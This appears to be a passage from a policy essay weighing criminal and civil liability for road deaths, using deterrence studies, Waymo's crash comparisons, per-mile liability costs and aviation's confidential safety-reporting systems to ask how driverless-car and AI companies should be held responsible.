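In 2016 Italy made road homicide a separate offence, with up to 12 years in prison for a drunk driver who kills one person and up to 18 for one who kills several. *Italian “Homicide Road Law”*, a study of every recorded road accident before and after the change, found no fall in deaths and weak evidence of an increase. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore also saw no apparent deterrent effect in the figures. Deaths and injuries had fallen more after 2003, when Italy introduced licence points that drivers could easily lose for ordinary offences, than they did after the 2016 law.

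Moderate penalties that drivers are likely to receive seem to work better. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers whose blood alcohol was just above a legal limit with otherwise similar drivers just below it. Those above the limit faced harsher punishment and were up to 17% less likely to be caught drink-driving again. At a higher limit, where penalties increased further, reoffending fell by another 9%. His data came from Washington State between 1999 and 2011, according to the University of Oregon's *Oregon study* (2015).

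*Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) used a similar method in Germany, where drivers caught speeding repeatedly within 365 days lose their licence for a month. The ban made them 20% less likely to reoffend within a year.

Both studies measured how punishment affected the people who received it, not whether the threat of punishment changed everyone else's driving. A Czech reform is better evidence on that question. It introduced penalty points, raised fines many times over and gave the traffic police more power. *A radical change in traffic law* uses neighbouring countries as a comparison and estimates that deaths fell by a third in the first three months, saving 127 lives. The effect did not last, possibly because drivers had expected more enforcement than they got.

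Longer sentences for causing death would therefore probably not make drivers much safer. Most drivers do not expect to kill anyone, so they have little reason to think about the sentence. A company with a large fleet can expect one of its vehicles to kill someone eventually, and can afford lawyers to explain the legal consequences. But nobody appears to have measured whether the threat of prosecution makes AI or car companies test their products more carefully. If executives respond as drivers do, frequent inspections and quick restrictions on permits would do more good than rare homicide trials.

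### The cost of delaying safer cars

The main objection to harsh liability is that it could delay machines that are safer than people. *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) warned that manufacturers might hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars, because product liability would make them responsible for crashes that drivers had previously paid for.

The best evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from Waymo, which compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

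| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer | 56 |

The first row implies that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whoever was at fault, and that human drivers would have been in about 58.

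Waymo did this analysis itself and benefits from the result. But it based its methods on peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data so that others can check the figures. The differences are also so large that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse them.

The comparison has other limits. It excludes freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Its benchmark is also the average human driver, rather than the careful and competent driver in Britain's law on automated vehicles.

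The figures also can't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because its cars haven't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. At the typical American rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over the same distance, with about a 4% chance of causing none. Even no deaths at all would therefore only just have been good evidence that the cars were safer than average.

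Koopman and Widen argue that a better average safety record is not enough to make a car acceptably safe. The car should also avoid negligent driving and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's results for pedestrians and cyclists are reassuring about the shifting of risk, but a good average does not excuse an individual car that runs a red light.

Whether such a company could afford to pay for every death depends on the size of the payment. The fleet in the previous section causes 2.4 deaths per billion miles, compared with 12 for human drivers. At $10 million per death, the company would owe $24 million for every billion miles, or 2.4 cents a mile. Few passengers would notice that in their fare. If every death cost as much as Tesla owes under the Benavides verdict, about $243 million, the company would owe 58 cents a mile, which could make many journeys uneconomic.

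Human drivers usually pay far less than $10 million per death. If they paid only the $50,000 that New York requires drivers to insure for, 12 deaths would cost them $600,000, or 0.06 cents a mile. The driverless fleet would then cause a fifth as many deaths as the human drivers, but its company would pay 40 times as much per mile. Strict liability could therefore encourage people to use the more dangerous human-driven cars, even if the damages were reasonable. Raising the insurance that human drivers must carry would lessen this distortion without reducing companies' liability.

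If liability delayed the fleet's first billion miles by a year, and human drivers covered that distance instead, 9.6 more people would die. So far, liability seems to have deterred companies less than was feared in the 2015 article. Waymo has expanded to 15 metropolitan areas even though anyone its cars injure can already sue it. Smaller companies without a parent as rich as Alphabet may find the risk harder to bear.

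The objection is harder to assess for chatbots because they have no equivalent of a crash rate. Nobody knows how many suicides a particular chatbot prevents or contributes to, so nobody can say whether making its developer more cautious would reduce deaths or increase them.

### Fear of prosecution and safety reports

Aviation experts have a different objection, that people hide mistakes if they might be prosecuted for them. Under international rules, accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

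Air traffic controllers in Denmark had been reluctant to report their own errors because they could be punished for them. In 2001 the country started a confidential system that protected people who reported, and controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, far more than before. The increase is good evidence that fear of punishment had kept them quiet, but it does not show how many accidents the extra reports prevented.

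In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and other aviation organisations signed a joint resolution against prosecuting people over accidents, except in cases of sabotage and wilful or especially serious reckless misconduct. That exception would still let prosecutors charge the taxi manager who postponed the fix for cyclists at dusk. The objection to prosecution is much stronger against France's negligence standard for companies.

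The argument that fear of prosecution discourages people from reporting mistakes is also stronger for individuals than for companies. An air traffic controller who hides a mistake may be the only person who knows about it, while a car company has logs and video that regulators can demand. Cruise left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although nobody was threatening to charge the company with homicide. It had permits and a reputation to lose, so a promise not to prosecute companies over deaths would not have removed its reasons for hiding the facts.

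Strict civil liability could make companies more willing to look for danger, whereas under a recklessness test managers benefit from never reading the logs. Marlow would have to pay for the cyclist's death whether or not anyone had read them, so it would benefit from finding the problem before the crash. Punitive damages that depend on what a company knew would weaken this incentive, because a frank test report could cost the company millions in court.

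Legislators could protect voluntary safety reports and still allow prosecutions. If a law barred prosecutors from using these reports as evidence but let them use the vehicle's data, Marlow's engineers could warn a regulator without having the warning used against them in court. Prosecutors would sometimes lose their best evidence of what managers knew, and a few reckless managers would probably go free.
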